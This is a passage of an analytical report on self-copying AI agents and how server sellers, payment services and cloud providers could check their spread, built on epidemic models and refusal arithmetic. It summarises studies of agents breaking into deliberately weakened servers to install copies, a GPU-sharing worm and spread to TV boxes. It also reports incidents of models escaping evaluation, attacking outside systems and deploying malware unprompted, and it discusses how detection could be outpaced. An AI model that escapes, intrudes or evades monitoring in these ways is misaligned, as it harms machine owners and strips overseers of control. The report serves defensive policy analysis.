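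Dogariu and Pouwelse ran the programs on a single computer, with a private version of the Bitcoin network and an imitation of the server marketplace. A simulated day took about 22 seconds. In one run, the first program received €10,000 and nothing more. That pays for about 3,060 days of server rent, shared among all the programs. The fleet grew to 33 programs within 25 days, and then none had enough money to make another copy. The last one expired on day 153.

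In the other run, the programs were meant to receive ten times their rent, but they got nearer five times because the simulated Bitcoin network was overloaded and about half of the payments never arrived. The computer could not handle a large fleet, so the researchers stopped the income whenever 60 programs were running and resumed it when the number fell to 40. The fleet stayed between about 40 and 80 programs for 510 simulated days, until the computer crashed. About 160 of 270 programs lasted fewer than 80 days, but a few rich ones kept producing replacements, so shutting down individual programs would have achieved little while the income lasted.

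Each copy also inherited a slightly altered "caution" setting, which determined how much money it kept in reserve. While programs had income, the less cautious ones copied themselves about 50 percent more often than the cautious ones. They did not die more often when income stopped, probably because it always resumed before their smaller reserves mattered. Selection therefore favoured programs that copied themselves quickly under these generous conditions.

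It is unclear whether such programs could earn enough from real customers to pay their rent. Their storage cost €241 per terabyte per month, roughly ten times the commercial price. Dogariu and Pouwelse suggest that people might pay this much to keep material online that other services refuse to host, but they left revenue to later work.

The whole fleet depended on one server marketplace, which Dogariu and Pouwelse list as a limitation. The programs have no way to switch to another seller, so a higher price would slow copying everywhere and an outage would stop it without warning. If the marketplace had refused to serve them, none could have renewed its lease or made a copy. However, this dependence is easy to remove, because adding a second marketplace with the same interface would require no changes to the programs' code. No seller refused a purchase in either run, so the experiment provides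 no evidence on how well a fleet would cope with a refusal.

The fleet's online code repository was another weak point, unrelated to servers or payments. Every program checked it once a minute and installed any change without verifying who had made it, so whoever controlled the repository could alter or stop the entire fleet. Dogariu and Pouwelse plan to replace this mechanism with a voting system.

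### Agents that break into GPU servers

The agents in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* attacked web servers that the researchers had deliberately made weak, instead of paying for machines. Each server had one easily exploited flaw, lacked defences such as intrusion detection, and stored its own login details where an intruder could find them. The flaws were of common types, but real web applications rarely expose login details this way. The researchers told the agent which server to attack and explicitly told it to install a copy of itself there. A run counted as a success if the copy answered requests.

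The agents that ran on Qwen models copied their own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), which anyone can download. Anthropic does not release Claude's weights, so the Claude agents installed a Qwen model instead. The table shows how often an agent took full control of the server and how often it left a working copy. The first two columns of results exclude runs in which the model refused the task, while the last counts refusals as failures.

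| Model | Took control | Working copy | Working copy, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 64% | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58% | 33% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 100% | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 100% | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 97% | 81% | 72% |

The Claude models had less trouble breaking into these weak servers than getting a large model to run on an unfamiliar machine. Opus 4 took control every time but seldom got the model running. Nine months later, Opus 4.6 usually got it running. Newer models would probably do better still.

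An agent that rents a server does not need to break in, because the seller gives it access. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* cites a similar earlier experiment, in which Pan and colleagues at Fudan University gave an agent access to the target machine from the start. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters copied itself there in 70 percent of runs. Fairly small, publicly downloadable models can therefore install copies of themselves on rented machines.

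The researchers ran the three-hop chain on four machines rented from three cloud companies, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They gave Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt on the first machine, and the agent and its copies completed the chain in 2 hours and 41 minutes. This single demonstration does not give a success rate. In repeated tests with the larger Qwen model, each starting from a successful copy, 9 percent of attempts succeeded at the second hop and 6 percent at the third. With one attempt at each hop, a three-hop chain would succeed about once in a thousand tries. An agent that can retry, or attack many servers at once, is much more likely to succeed.

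However, the agent also has to find suitable servers, which these tests did not require. Qwen3.6-27B needs one A100, a data-centre GPU, and the larger Qwen model needs two of the faster H100s. Few servers reachable from the Internet have such GPUs. The researchers think finding vulnerable servers with these GPUs is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory.

Defenders might also notice the copying, because the larger model's weights take up about 119 gigabytes. Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* said that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would probably look suspicious. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) says the covert spread of a current model should be easy to detect, although better hardware and algorithms may change this.

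Palisade's researchers are less confident that anyone would notice the copying. Companies that work with AI routinely move large models and start GPU jobs, and the agents did not always transfer the files in the same way. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes, while a 2024 report by the security company Mandiant put the median time to detect an intrusion at 10 days. In that time, an agent that always had a vulnerable server ready could set up at least 240 copies one after another. Whether anyone notices therefore depends on how closely the owner watches the GPU servers.

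### A worm that shares stolen GPUs

A self-copying agent can spread to machines that have no GPU. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine, that the researchers built around a downloadable language model that runs on one GPU. When the worm captures a machine with a GPU, it installs the model there. Copies on machines without a GPU send their queries to a captured machine that has one.

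The researchers released the worm 15 times on an isolated network of 33 machines, which included Linux servers, Windows computers and small connected devices. They had given the machines vulnerabilities common in company networks. In seven days, the worm took control of 23.1 machines on average and copied itself to 20.4 of them. The longest chain of copies was seven generations. The worm also used published security advisories to exploit three vulnerabilities that became public after the model's training had ended. It can look for another flaw when one is fixed, whereas an ordinary worm that relies on the fixed flaw is stopped.

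The worm doesn't buy servers or use any AI company's service, so Guan and colleagues conclude that such companies cannot stop it by refusing requests or limiting use. They add that no single machine controls the worm, since every captured GPU machine can run the model. But a copy on a device without a GPU cannot plan an attack unless it can reach a machine that has one. If a network has only a few GPU machines, disconnecting all of them would disable the rest of the worm. This is close to targeted immunization, but the defender would choose machines by their hardware instead of their number of links.

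The researchers measured how far the worm could spread and deliberately gave it no means of hiding. The experiment does not show how long the worm would last on a network whose staff were trying to remove it.

### Household devices

Agents may not need data-centre GPUs. Zhou and Freeman (2026) investigated cheap connected devices for Anthropic in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*. Saxton (2026) reports in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* that Zhou and Freeman bought 15 Android TV boxes for about $55 each and ran a 26-billion-parameter model across all of them. The model produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, so a 1,000-token reply would take about 43 minutes.

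In another test, the downloadable model GLM-5.2 spread to all eight emulated Android devices in four of five trials. Zhou and Freeman treat this result as an upper bound because the devices required no authentication. A Chinese news report, 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事*, adds that GLM-5.2 was installing a different model with 8 billion parameters. As in the tests with Claude, a stronger model installed a weaker one.

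No model small enough for such devices can yet spread without help. Zhou and Freeman found that models of up to 30 billion parameters can already complete many of the individual steps but make mistakes when combining them. If small models keep improving at their past rate, they will match GLM-5.2 on these tests by the end of 2026. Zhou and Freeman expect a population of such models to grow slowly, taking days to double, but to be hard to shut down because it would have no central point.

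It would also have little computing power. Kimwolf is a real network of more than two million hijacked devices, most of them cheap TV boxes and routers. The researchers estimate, according to 华尔街见闻, that it could run about 133,000 copies of the 26-billion-parameter model, but with the combined output of only about 40 H100 GPUs. At the prices in the Palisade study, renting 40 H100s costs $100 to $160 an hour. Hijacked household devices might therefore help an agent survive, but an agent that needs computing power has a strong reason to rent GPUs or attack a data centre.

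### What one copy costs

The next table compares the hardware for one copy in these experiments. The monthly GPU prices are for a copy that runs all the time, at the hourly rates given in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*.

| Copy | Hardware | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Program without a language model | Server with 400 GB of storage | €98 per 30 days |
| Qwen3.6-27B | One A100 GPU | $720–1,440 per 30 days |
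| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Two H100 GPUs | $3,600–5,760 per 30 days |
| 26-billion-parameter model | 15 TV boxes | $825 to buy |

A language model is therefore much more expensive to keep running than the programs built by Dogariu and Pouwelse. If a euro is worth about a dollar, their €10,000 would pay for one copy of Qwen3.6-27B for 200 to 400 days, or 33 copies for one to two weeks. An agent that rents its machines needs a large, steady income, and a supplier can refuse each renewal. If the agent breaks into machines instead, their owners pay the running costs.

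The two smaller models that copied themselves in the Palisade tests have 27 and 35 billion parameters, which is small enough for the best consumer graphics cards. As capable models shrink, renting a machine to run them becomes cheaper, and a larger number of privately owned machines become worth breaking into.

### Uninstructed copying and incidents outside the laboratory

In all the language-model tests described so far, someone told the agent to spread. There is less evidence on whether agents would copy themselves without being told to. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* cites a 2025 experiment by Zhang and colleagues, in which more than half of the models tested tried to copy themselves under operational pressure when they had access to a computing cluster. But the UK's AI Security Institute reported no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, although its measure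 of the models' ability to copy themselves rose from 5 to 60 percent between 2023 and 2025.

Agents may also use self-copying software to pursue some other goal. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* describes an Anthropic experiment with three instances of the same Claude model. Each had to rewrite a shared program in a different programming language, and the agents ended up using self-replicating malware against one another, though nobody had asked them to. Such malware is much simpler than an agent that copies itself.

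Agents have also broken into real companies' systems. According to the security company ReversingLabs, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that a model under evaluation had exploited a previously unknown flaw, escaped onto the Internet and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) notes that OpenAI agents operated undetected inside another organisation's infrastructure for days. The AI Security Institute later described 19 cases of agents taking sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during cybersecurity tests.

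These incidents make it hard to dismiss the laboratory break-ins as a product of weak targets, but they are evidence only of intrusion. To last, a population of copies would have to keep finding or paying for machines while defenders searched for it, and none of the experiments has shown agents doing that.

### Which suppliers can intervene

An agent that rents its machines needs a server seller and a payment service. It may also use a model repository such as Hugging Face. In some of the Palisade runs, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the machine it was on, although nobody had suggested this. But refusing downloads would not stop an agent that already has the weights, since every working copy can pass them on.

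An agent that breaks into a machine can avoid all of these suppliers, but the machine's owner may have a supplier that can help. If the owner rents the machine from a cloud company, that company can look for unusual GPU use or large transfers and disconnect the machine. Each of the three companies whose machines formed the three-hop chain could have cut it this way. The company has a good chance of noticing the agent if the GPU was idle before the break-in, but a much smaller one if the customer already runs language models on it. A TV box in a living room isn't hosted by a cloud company, and its owner may never look for an intruder. The Internet provider is then the only supplier that still carries the agent's traffic.

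Some attacks do not need another machine. *Share-Borne AI Virus* tests text that makes an AI assistant spread the same text to other assistants through shared files. This spreads instructions, not copies of the agent, and the instructions run on assistants the victims already use. In one run, a single file caused 22 of the 30 infections. *Share-Borne AI Virus* therefore suggests screening the most widely shared files first, which applies targeted immunization to files. The attacker also has to keep a service online for the infected assistants to contact, so the company hosting it could interrupt the attack.

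Checks by server sellers and payment services therefore affect agents that rent machines, while agents that break in are mostly a problem for the machines' owners and hosts. The same agent might do both. If a seller turns it away, it could try another seller or break into a server. If it breaks in, a defender who counts only completed purchases would wrongly conclude that the seller's check had stopped it.

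## Is a supplier a hub?

A large supplier resembles a hub in having far more links than most of its neighbours, but its links carry something different. Hubs matter in epidemics because they pass on infection, whereas a supplier provides its customers with computing or payment services. Checks by server sellers and payment services still affect agents that rent the machines they run on, which is why the largest suppliers look like an obvious place to stop those agents.

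A supplier can be compared to a hub using a network in which the nodes are agents and suppliers and each link is a purchase. An agent that rents a server and pays through a payment service has two links. If the network also includes lawful customers, a server seller with 10,000 customers has 10,000 links, of which perhaps a dozen lead to agents.

### What passes along a purchase

Epidemiologists use networks of this kind for infections that alternate between two groups. Pastor-Satorras and colleagues give the examples of malaria, which passes between mosquitoes and people, and hospital infections that pass between patients and their caregivers. Gómez-Gardeñes, Latora and colleagues (2007), in *Spreading of sexually transmitted diseases in heterosexual populations*, derived the SIS threshold for an infection that passes only between men and women. If a and s stand for the two groups, the infection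 persists when

λaλs > ⟨k⟩a⟨k⟩s / (⟨k²⟩a⟨k²⟩s)

where λa and λs are the spreading rates in the two directions. The right side is above zero in any finite network, so there can be no epidemic if either spreading rate is zero. A server seller does not turn into an agent when an agent rents from it, and it does not turn its other customers into agents. Both rates are therefore zero. Agents can still multiply, because one agent makes another, and the seller only provides the machine on which the new copy runs. Its role is closer to that of food in the growth of an animal population than to that of mosquitoes in malaria.

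A hub's degree counts twice in the epidemic threshold, because a hub both catches the infection and passes it on. A supplier does neither, so its importance grows only in proportion to the purchases it handles. A supplier that handles 30 percent of the agents' server purchases can prevent at most 30 percent of their new copies by refusing to sell, and fewer if the agents it refuses buy elsewhere.

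### Links that form on demand

An agent forms a link to a seller when it needs a server, and if that seller refuses, it can ask another. Targeted immunization can still work when links change like this. In *Controlling Contagion Processes in Time-Varying Networks*, Liu, Perra and colleagues (2013) simulated SIS infections on networks whose links all disappear after one time step. At each step, some nodes become active and contact a few others at random, and a small minority are active far more often than the rest. Immunizing the most active 1 percent of nodes ended the epidemic. Simulations on the records of almost five million phone calls among 93,190 people agreed well with the theory.

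Changing links can even help the defender. *Epidemic spreading in evolving networks* (Schwarzkopf, Rákos and Mukamel, 2010) found that rewiring a scale-free network typically suppresses an infection. When the degree exponent γ is above 3, rewiring raises the epidemic threshold. When γ is between 2 and 3, it lowers the number of infected nodes if the infection rate is small. *Epidemic dynamics on an adaptive network* (Gross) studied susceptible nodes that protect themselves by moving links away from infected neighbours.

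A blocked purchase differs from all of these because the agent itself looks for the new link. In the model by Liu and colleagues, a contact with an immune node has no effect, and the node that made the contact does not look for a replacement.

### Refusing agents without cutting off the cloud

Immunizing a hub amounts to deleting it, but deleting a large cloud company would cut off its lawful customers. Governments have cut off such customers by blocking just parts of these companies. In April 2018, Russia tried to stop the messaging service Telegram by blocking 18 networks that Amazon and Google used. Courthouse News reported an estimate of about 16 million blocked addresses, and businesses from language schools to car dealerships said their web services had stopped working. According to Fortune (2018), Telegram's founder said the service was still available to most people in Russia.

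Spain has had a similar problem with blocking pirated football streams. A court order from December 2024 requires Internet providers to block addresses linked to the streams during matches, but many unrelated websites share those addresses. Stan (2026), in *Spain's LALIGA blocks knocked out 500,000+ websites*, reports that OONI, a project that measures Internet censorship, found the blocks had taken down more than 500,000 legitimate sites. One of the sites hit was the support forum of Movistar, whose parent company had helped to obtain the order. Van der Sar, in *Movistar Blocks Its Own Support Forum Under LaLiga Anti-Piracy Order*, writes that the forum became unreachable on a Saturday night and moved from Cloudflare to Amazon's network the next day. Movistar did not explain the move, but it shows how quickly a customer can change suppliers.

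The damage depends on whose addresses a government blocks. *Evaluating Practical Enumeration and Blocking Attacks on the Snowflake Circumvention System* (2026), which measured the damage from blocking a tool for evading censorship, found that harm to other websites rises sharply once the blocklist includes major clouds such as Amazon.

All these blocks came from outside the supplier and affected every customer behind a blocked address. A supplier can act on individual accounts, so immunizing it would in practice mean making it refuse agents while still serving everyone else. To do that, it has to distinguish agents from other customers. It will miss some agents, so the protection is leaky, and it will also turn away some lawful customers.

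### Three meanings of concentration

"Concentration" can refer to a supplier's share of the whole market, its share of the agents' own purchases, or the difficulty of replacing it. When agents buy their machines, only the last two affect how fast the agents spread, so a concentrated market may not give a defender a few good targets.

Competition authorities usually measure market concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of the firms' percentage market shares. In an example from the US Department of Justice, four firms with 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent of a market have an HHI of 900 + 900 + 400 + 400 = 2,600. A market with a single firm scores 10,000, and the department considers a market above 1,800 highly concentrated.

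The HHI can be high even if agents avoid all the large firms. Suppose another seller has 1 percent of the market but asks its customers no questions, and agents buy 80 percent of their servers there. This seller adds one point to the HHI, but it matters more to the defender than all the other sellers combined.

How hard it is to replace a supplier also depends on who is buying. *Cloud services market investigation* (2025), by the UK's competition regulator, the CMA, treats market concentration and barriers to switching as separate problems. It found that fewer than 1 percent of cloud customers switch provider each year. Customers must pay to move their data out, features and interfaces differ between clouds, and staff may lack the skills to use another one.

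Few of these barriers apply to an agent that wants a server for a new copy, because the copy has no old data to move and no staff to retrain. In the Palisade tests, the same agent and its copies worked on machines from three cloud companies. The low switching rate of lawful customers is therefore poor evidence that agents would stay with a supplier that refused them. But agents could find even a market with many small sellers hard to use if every seller demanded the same proof of identity.

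### When copies outpace takedowns

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, describe how an agent could become independent of any one supplier. They call an agent self-sovereign if it can pay for its own operation, adapt, and continue without human help. An agent that earns enough to cover its costs may still depend on one host or account, and whoever controls that can shut it down. Once it can set up copies elsewhere, the loss of one machine no longer ends the lineage, meaning the original agent and all its descendants. Qu and colleagues give this condition for a lineage to persist:

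rate of new copies > rate of takedowns

If a copy sets up new ones at an average rate b and is taken down at rate d, it produces an average of R = b/d new copies before it is gone. The copies keep spreading only if R > 1, just as an infection in a homogeneous network keeps spreading only if each infected node causes more than one new infection on average.

*Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) reaches a similar condition by considering attempts to add agents. If 20 percent of agents disappear in the time one attempt takes, and a successful attempt adds one agent, the population grows only if more than 20 percent of attempts succeed. A supplier can lower the success rate by refusing purchases, or raise the loss rate by shutting down active accounts. A shortage of computing power reduces the number of agents each success adds.

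### A model of substitution

A simple model illustrates how refusals change R. Its numbers are examples, not measurements. Suppose that an agent needs one purchase for each new copy, and that R is R₀ when no supplier refuses. Supplier i handles a share sᵢ of the agents' purchases and blocks a share eᵢ of those. Agents complete a share r of the blocked purchases with another supplier, where r is the substitution rate. The share of purchases that fail for good is (1 − r) Σ sᵢeᵢ, so

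R = R₀[1 − (1 − r) Σ sᵢeᵢ]

If three suppliers together handle 60 percent of the agents' purchases and block 90 percent of those, they block 54 percent of all purchases. The table shows the number of copies in the tenth generation alone in this case, at different substitution rates, starting from 100 agents with R₀ = 1.5.

| Substitution rate r | Purchases that fail for good | R | Copies in the tenth generation |
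|---|---|---|---|
| No blocking | 0% | 1.50 | about 5,800 |
| 0.9 | 5.4% | 1.42 | about 3,300 |
| 0.75 | 13.5% | 1.30 | about 1,400 |
| 0.5 | 27% | 1.10 | about 250 |
| 0.25 | 40.5% | 0.89 | about 30 |
| 0 | 54% | 0.69 | about 2 |

Growth stops only if r is below about 0.38, so the same three suppliers with the same checks can end the lineage or barely slow it, depending on how often a refused agent finds another seller. But even at r = 0.5, where the lineage still grows, the tenth generation is 96 percent smaller than it would be without blocking.

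If the substitution rate r is zero, the model reduces to a standard formula for imperfect vaccines. *Effectiveness of Adapted COVID-19 Vaccines and Ability to Establish Herd Immunity* gives the share of people to vaccinate as (1 − 1/R₀)/E, where E is the vaccine's effectiveness. With R₀ = 1.5 and E = 0.9, that share is 37 percent. If r is 0.5 instead, suppliers with 90 percent effective checks would have to cover 74 percent of the agents' purchases.

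A low substitution rate is hard to achieve if agents can try again. Suppose a refused agent makes one more attempt, choosing a supplier at random in the same proportions as before. The second attempt succeeds 46 percent of the time, so r is 0.46 and R is 1.06, which is enough to keep the lineage growing. If every supplier blocked 90 percent of attempts independently, an agent would need up to 11 attempts per copy to get R above one. Extending checks to more suppliers blocks more first attempts and also leaves refused agents fewer places to try next.

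Requiring two kinds of purchase also helps. If server sellers prevent 27 percent of copies and payment services independently prevent 27 percent of the rest, 53 percent of attempts get past both and R falls to 0.80. The gain is smaller if one false identity gets an agent past both checks.

The model leaves out three effects that could matter. Agents may learn to avoid strict suppliers before being refused, which lowers those suppliers' share sᵢ without any recorded refusals. Copies made by breaking into machines add to R, and sellers' checks don't reduce them. But suppliers that refuse to renew a lease shorten the lives of existing copies, which lowers R₀.

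### When a supplier does act like a hub

Targeting suppliers works like targeted immunization when agents can't switch to another supplier. If one supplier handles every purchase, r is zero and R is R₀(1 − e). With R₀ = 1.5, that supplier can end the lineage by blocking just over a third of purchases. The seedbox programs built by Dogariu and Pouwelse were in this position because they could buy from only one server marketplace.

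Several suppliers can act like a single supplier if they share their bans. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), each cloud provider's records currently cover only its own customers, and a customer refused by one provider can spread its work across others or across countries. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that providers verify who their customers are, through know-your-customer (KYC) checks, and that the results be compared with global watchlists. Shared bans could lower r even if no single supplier became better at spotting agents. They work only if an agent cannot easily obtain a new identity after each refusal.

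The proposal also applies only to customers who use more than a set amount of computing power, because its purpose is to control the training of large models. An agent that rents one GPU per copy could stay far below any such limit. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) comes closer to what a defender against self-copying agents needs. It suggests strong identity checks, or proof that the customer is human, at cloud companies, online financial services and websites where people sell their work. Checks at those websites would target the agents' income instead of their spending.

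Many suppliers may also depend on the same company. The CMA notes that smaller sellers of cloud platforms rely on the infrastructure of other clouds. Agents that switch from one such seller to another may end up on the same company's machines, and that company could refuse them whichever seller they use. But it would need a way to recognize them, because its direct customer is the seller and it may not know who the seller's customers are.

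A supplier becomes a hub in the full epidemiological sense if agents break into the systems it uses to manage its customers' machines. It can then be infected and infect others, so the threshold for two groups applies, and market share does matter. Suppose each customer uses one supplier at a time and changes suppliers often. The ratio ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ is then 1 for customers, and for suppliers it equals the number of customers multiplied by HHI/10,000, with market shares measured in customers. With 10,000 customers and the four firms from the earlier example, an infection persists if λaλs exceeds 1/2,600. If the customers were spread evenly over 100 firms, the threshold would be 1/100.

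There is some evidence that agents can exploit a provider's own systems. Crawley and Tanaka point out that in the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents created a message board inside the company's internal infrastructure, where they shared vulnerabilities and coordinated attacks on outside systems. The board helped agents work together but did not spread copies of them to customers. If an intrusion did spread copies to customers, the right response would be to secure the supplier's management systems, because checks on new customers would do little to stop it.

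### Fewer agents or none

Qu and colleagues doubt that any of this could eliminate self-sovereign agents. They argue that central control affects only how common such agents are, because the agents can run on several providers in different countries and pay from cryptocurrency wallets that work without any institution's support.

If R is 0.69, which is below the epidemic threshold of 1, a lineage that starts with one agent eventually ends. It has an average of about 3.2 members in total, 1/(1 − 0.69).

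These views are compatible if people keep releasing new agents. Ten releases a month at R = 0.69 would lead to about 32 agents a month, so some agents might always exist even though every lineage died out. Suppliers' checks would determine how many copies followed each release, but could not prevent the release.

A more serious problem is that agents can keep spreading even when their average R is below one. In the example with three strict suppliers, agents make 40 percent of their purchases from sellers that refuse nobody. If copies inherit their parent's choice of seller, a lineage that buys only from those sellers still has an R of 1.5. It soon makes up almost the whole population, even if the average R across all agents was 0.69 at the start. To end every lineage, the defender would have to get R below one for agents that use the most permissive sellers.

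Those sellers may have few suitable servers. If they have only 50, about 50 agents can survive on them, however many the lineage could otherwise produce. Qu and colleagues' claim describes this outcome well. They also argue that a small number of agents could do disproportionate harm, so a defender should not assume that a small population is safe.

Agents may be able to run in some places that no supplier can control. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes agents that run on decentralized computing networks, inside protected hardware that hides their keys from everyone, including whoever deployed them. No single participant can stop such an agent. It must still earn enough to keep running, though, and some lineages have died out under market pressure in Spore.fun, a live system where agents hold their own money and breed successors. *The Closing Window* (2026) expects that if a dangerous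 model's weights became public, it could very likely run on unmonitored clusters. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* considers it fairly straightforward to shut down a system confined to data centres, but is unsure whether anyone could shut down one that had spread widely across personal computers.

If checks leave R slightly above one, many lineages can still die out by chance. When copies appear and disappear at constant rates, a lineage that starts with one agent dies out with probability 1/R, which is two in three for R = 1.5 and about nine in ten for R = 1.10. Large releases are much less likely to die out this way, and a lineage that starts with 100 agents at R = 1.10 has only about one chance in 10,000 of doing so.

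Reducing the number of agents could matter even more if they work together. In Crawley and Tanaka's model, larger groups succeed more often, so a population can shrink when it is small and grow when it is large. In one example, a group of 16 agents succeeds in 10 percent of attempts, but growth requires 20 percent, which the population reaches only above a critical size of about 463 agents. If agents disappeared a quarter faster, growth would require 25 percent and the critical size would rise to about 2,900. With such a threshold, a defender could end a lineage by reducing it below the critical size, without closing every supplier to it. This is a theoretical prediction, and Crawley and Tanaka do not know whether any current population has one. If one does, a supplier's checks could also pass tests on a few agents but fail against thousands.

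## Cloud providers as checkpoints

Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the obvious companies to ask for checks on self-copying agents, because they rent out most of the world's cloud computing. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon had 26 percent of enterprise spending on cloud infrastructure, Microsoft 19 percent and Google 16 percent, according to Synergy Research Group figures reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). Their combined 61 percent of the $168 billion market was down slightly from 63 percent a year earlier (Synergy Research Group, *Cloud Market Share Trends*, 2025).

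Alibaba and Oracle followed with 4 percent each and SpaceX with 3 percent, and another 15 companies had 1 or 2 percent each. These shares give a Herfindahl–Hirschman index of about 1,360, well below the 1,800 threshold for a highly concentrated market. If the three largest providers refuse a buyer, the buyer still has many others to try.

The shares also measure lawful spending, which is poor evidence of where agents would buy. An agent that rents a single GPU adds almost nothing to the total, and if it uses a stolen account, its purchases count as the victim's.

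### Identity checks and quotas for new accounts

A provider can first refuse an agent when someone opens an account. It can ask for proof of identity and a payment method in the same name. This stops an agent that has money but no identity the provider will accept, and it makes a closed account harder to replace. If a person set the agent up under their own name, the check may not stop the agent, but it gives investigators a name to look for. The check also delays lawful customers and requires them to trust the provider with their documents, and people who lack the right documents may be unable to buy.

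Weak checks do not stop automated sign-ups. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a group that had created more than 130,000 accounts on several cloud platforms to mine cryptocurrency at the platforms' expense (*PurpleUrchin Bypasses CAPTCHA and Steals Cloud Platform Resources*, 2023). At its peak, the group opened three to five accounts a minute on the software-hosting site GitHub.

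A quota limits how much a new account can rent until its owner has a record of paying. Since one copy of a capable model can run on a single GPU, a quota of one GPU would force an agent to open a new account for every copy. With a quota of eight, one accepted identity could support eight copies. Quotas and identity checks therefore work best together. They hold back new companies that need many GPUs at once, and the provider loses or delays those sales. Neither control does much to stop a thief who takes over an established account, because its owner has already passed the checks and may have a high quota.

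### Monitoring and suspension

After the sale, a provider can watch how customers use their machines and suspend accounts that look abusive. This shortens the lives of existing copies and so lowers R, the average number of new copies that each one makes. If R is 1.5, shortening the average lifetime by more than a third brings R below one, even if every agent passes the checks at sign-up. However, lifetimes must fall by this much at every provider the agents use.

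A copy is difficult to recognize because its GPU runs a language model and exchanges data with the Internet, as do the GPUs of many lawful AI companies. A provider would probably learn more by comparing accounts, such as by looking for groups of new customers that share a payment source and install the same software in the same order.

Even accurate monitoring would flag mostly lawful customers if agents are rare. Suppose 100 of a provider's million accounts belong to agents, and monitoring flags 90 percent of those accounts but only 0.1 percent of the rest. It would flag 90 agents and about 1,000 lawful customers. The provider could review each flagged account, which takes time, or suspend them all at once and cut off about 11 lawful customers for each agent.

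Suspension stops every machine in an account, so it works well against agents that keep many copies in one account. A mistaken suspension can do serious damage for the same reason. In May 2024, a configuration error at Google Cloud deleted the account of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund, and more than half a million members could not see their savings online for about a week. Although UniSuper was not suspended for abuse, the case shows how much a customer can lose with one account.

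### Sharing bans

A suspended customer can open an account elsewhere unless providers share their bans. The table gives an idea of how much sharing would help, using values of R from the substitution model. It assumes that R is 1.5 without any blocking, that agents' purchases follow the market shares above, and that a refused agent picks another provider at random and keeps the same identity. It also assumes that the three largest providers each block 90 percent of agents and that the others block none on their own.

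| Further attempts after a refusal | No sharing | Bans shared by the largest three | Bans shared by all providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1.05 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| Two | 1.25 | 1.19 | 0.68 |

Sharing among the largest three achieves little, because the agents they refuse can still use the other 39 percent of the market. If all providers share, growth stops however often an agent tries again, unless it can use a new identity each time. In that case no provider recognizes it, and the first column applies.

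A shared ban also makes mistakes more harmful, because a lawful customer whom one provider wrongly suspends would lose access to all of them. A shared list would therefore need a quick way to appeal. Providers may also hesitate to share customer information without legal protection. The Cloud Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would partly address this by letting providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Department of Commerce. According to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026), its sponsor Josh Gottheimer said it would give companies the legal clarity to do so. However, these reports would not by themselves warn other providers.

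### Two large bills within a day

Two incidents from 2026 show how slowly some of these controls react. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* describes a three-person agency whose Amazon bill was normally $10 to $15 a month. Attackers stole access keys from one of its servers and used them to run Claude models through Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting access to AI models. Amazon charged the agency $14,000 in a single day.

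The agency had planned to run a chatbot on a cheap model for less than $100. But the agency's keys gave full access to Bedrock, and in 2025 Amazon had removed the setting that kept models off until the customer enabled them. A spending limit of ten times the agency's usual monthly bill would have allowed the chatbot and stopped the thieves at about 1 percent of what they actually spent. Such a limit would also interrupt a lawful customer whose product suddenly became popular.

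In the other case, an operator willingly gave an AI agent full access to an Amazon account and a deadline to scan DN42, a network run by hobbyists. The agent rented five servers with 48 processors each, along with other services, and then repeated the order several times. The operator noticed a day later, when Amazon charged their card $6,531.30. Members of the community estimated that a server costing $5 a month could have done the job.

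In both cases the card charge revealed the problem. According to InfoQ, Amazon's billing data can lag by up to 24 hours, and its budget controls rely on that data, so they act after the money is spent. Amazon's activity log records a server rental within minutes, so customers who set an alert on it can respond almost at once. They can also block an account from renting large machines.

At the pace of the Palisade tests, an agent could set up 24 to 48 copies, one after another, in the day it took a billing alert to arrive. At the rental prices in that study, the stolen $14,000 would also have paid for 290 to 580 A100 GPUs for a day, if the account's quota allowed it. Closing the account would stop those machines, but not any copies that had already moved elsewhere.

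Neither incident involved self-copying, and two cases are too few to show how quickly providers usually respond. But in both, someone spent heavily through a real, paying customer's account, so identity checks would have made no difference.

Providers also have mixed incentives. Amazon cut the DN42 bill by 71 percent, to $1,894, so abuse can cost a provider money. But as long as the customer pays, the provider earns more when an account rents more. Requiring providers to bear losses above a customer's usual spending would give them a stronger reason to make alerts faster.

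### Proposals to make providers check their customers

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government require cloud companies to identify customers who use very large amounts of computing power. Under the scheme, which is modelled on the know-your-customer rules for banks, providers would also keep records and report high-risk customers to the government. Egan and Heim argued that rented computing is easier to control than chips, because a provider can limit the amount or suspend access at any time, whereas a seller cannot take back a chip.

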